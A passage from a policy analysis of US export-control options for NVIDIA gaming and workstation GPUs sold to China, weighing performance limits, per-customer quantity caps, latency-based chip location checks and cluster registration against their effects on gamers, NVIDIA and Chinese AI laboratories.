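BIS could apply its data-centre thresholds to every card, however the manufacturer markets it. NVIDIA would then need a licence to send the RTX 4090D or the RTX Pro 5500 to China, and would have to file a notice even for the RTX 3090. Cheaper gaming cards of the RTX 4090's generation probably have a similar performance density, so any with more than about 30% of the RTX 4090's TPP would need a licence too.

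Chinese gamers would suffer most, because they would lose legal access to nearly all fast new cards. NVIDIA would lose those sales and the RTX Pro 5500 orders, which would be worth about $68 billion if it could fill all six million from October. Chinese laboratories would lose their best legal source of new hardware but could keep using and trading the cards already in the country.

IAPS advises BIS to keep the exemption for now, because chip designers can work around technical definitions and nobody had yet proposed one good enough to replace the distinction. It would prefer BIS to refuse the notice procedure for future gaming cards that are well suited to large AI jobs. But the RTX Pro 5500 does not need that procedure, so a refusal would not affect it. IAPS also suggests voiding the warranties of gaming cards in data centres, but rebuilt cards have no warranty, so this would not affect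 their owners.

BIS could instead end the exemption only for workstation cards. That would stop the RTX Pro 5500 with little harm to gamers, but NVIDIA might respond by selling a gaming card with more memory. China could also retaliate. It threatened countermeasures over the November rule on remote access, according to *China threatens "countermeasures"* (Ferreira, 2026).

### Lower speed or bandwidth limits

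Halving the TPP limit to 2,400 would cover the RTX 4090D and RTX Pro 5500 but not the RTX 3090. A laboratory buying new cards just under the limit would need nearly seven of them to match one H100, compared with just over three now. It would also need more servers and electricity, and the extra cards would have to exchange more data over slow links.

A lower bandwidth limit would slow inference more. At 900 GB per second, a successor to the RTX Pro 5500 would answer a single user about a third more slowly. Games need memory bandwidth too, so Chinese gamers would get worse cards under either limit. NVIDIA would have to design another product for China, as it did with the A800, the RTX 4090D and the RTX 5090D V2.

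The main objection also comes from this history. NVIDIA can design a card just below any new limit, and customers can make up for its lower speed by buying more cards. A limit low enough to prevent this would restrict ordinary gaming cards.

Congress may soon add a separate limit. The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced in December 2025, would require the government to notify Congress before allowing sales to adversaries of any processor at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reports that a House committee later approved a version that would also stop NVIDIA from selling its newer Blackwell chips to Chinese customers for at least two years. By 8 December 2026 the House had added the act to its annual defence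 bill, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

The effect on desktop cards will depend on the definitions. The RTX 5090 and RTX Pro 5500 are Blackwell products, but lawmakers were mainly discussing data-centre chips. The RTX Pro 5500 has a higher TPP than the H20 but far less memory bandwidth, so it might or might not count as equally capable.

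### Limits on total quantity

The United States could limit how much computing power each customer buys instead of how fast each card is. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, a collection of policy proposals, recommends a version of this for AI chips. BIS already has a licence exception that lets a company receive a limited amount of computing power each year. The proposal would lower that cap, except for chips with features that help detect smuggling or prevent misuse. This would give chipmakers a reason to add those features.

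A similar cap could apply to gaming and workstation cards sold to China. For illustration, a cap of 1,000 H100-equivalents per customer per year would let a company buy about 3,300 RTX Pro 5500s annually. Weimob's order for 5,000 would exceed the cap, and a firm that wanted a million cards in one year would have to buy them through about 300 separate customers.

Such a cap would hardly affect gamers, who don't need thousands of cards. Most university laboratories would be unaffected too, since even the 96 RTX 5090s at Tsinghua equal only about 20 H100s. NVIDIA would keep its retail market in China but lose its largest orders, so the cap would mainly hurt the companies most able to train large models.

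A cap would be hard to enforce because buyers could resell their cards or rent them out. A large firm could buy through subsidiaries and distributors, or rent from smaller companies that had each stayed under the cap. Weimob already plans to lease out spare capacity and resell hardware. BIS would have to trace sales inside China, where it has little power to investigate. A cap would probably still make it hard to hide an order for a million cards, but it would not stop someone from gathering a few thousand.

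### Location checks on chips

The Chip Security Act, which the House has also added to its defence bill, would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three possible methods: inspections, statements from the companies involved, and signals from the chips themselves.

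In the last method, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slower reply is inconclusive, because a poor connection can also cause a delay.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, publicly called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA has not confirmed his account.

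If the final law covers every chip on BIS's control list, it will apply to new RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s but not to the RTX 4090D or RTX Pro 5500, which are exempt from that list. Location checks could then help reveal when a shop's RTX 5090s had ended up in Shenzhen. Gamers outside China might have to let their cards go online from time to time and report a location, which many would dislike. NVIDIA would have to run the system, and Chinese officials who already suspect American chips of containing back doors would have a new reason to reject them.

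The checks would make newly smuggled cards riskier for Chinese laboratories to buy but would not affect old or legally imported ones. Workshops already install modified firmware on some of the cards they rebuild, and doing so might remove a check that relies on firmware. A check built into the GPU would be harder to remove, but it could be added only to future chips.

### Registering or inspecting large clusters

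Another approach is to regulate the cluster. An operator would have to register once its chips together exceeded some number of H100-equivalents, and inspectors could visit. China would have to agree, because the United States cannot inspect a server room in Shenzhen on its own authority.

The table shows how many RTX 4090s it would take to reach various illustrative limits. The number depends on which measure of speed the regulator uses.

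| Limit in H100-equivalents | RTX 4090s, by 16-bit speed | RTX 4090s, by 8-bit speed | Power for the 16-bit number of cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 96 | 48 | 43 kW |
| 100 | 600 | 300 | 270 kW |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 2.7 MW |
| 10,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 | 27 MW |

Whether a limit covers a cluster can depend on the number format used to measure speed. The 64 RTX 4090s that researchers used to test MEPipe equal about 11 H100s by 16-bit speed and 21 by 8-bit speed, so a limit of 16 H100 equivalents would cover them only if it used 8-bit speed. Those cards could train a 13-billion-parameter model in about a month.

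A low limit would also be very hard to enforce. Shop sales of gaming cards leave few records, and the cards often change hands afterwards, so a register of owners would soon be out of date. A workshop may move the GPU to a new board, in which case the serial number on the original board would no longer identify the chip.

Even an accurate register of cards would not be enough, because an internet café with 96 RTX 4090s has the same peak speed as a small AI cluster. Inspectors would also have to check how the machines are connected and what they are running. An operator could also split the cards between several buildings, each below the limit, and link them for a training run. Slow connections would restrict the size of the run, but two small sites could still work together.

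Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, so an operator could move chips out before the inspectors arrive. This weakness applies to any portable hardware, but gaming cards would be especially easy to move because each is a separate board that a worker can pull out of a server.

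Large clusters are easier to find. Six thousand RTX 4090s draw up to 2.7 megawatts, almost four times as much as the 1,000 H100s they replace, and they need hundreds of servers and a large network. A limit in the thousands of H100-equivalents could therefore work for gaming cards too, but a limit low enough to cover a university's server room would miss many of the clusters it applied to.
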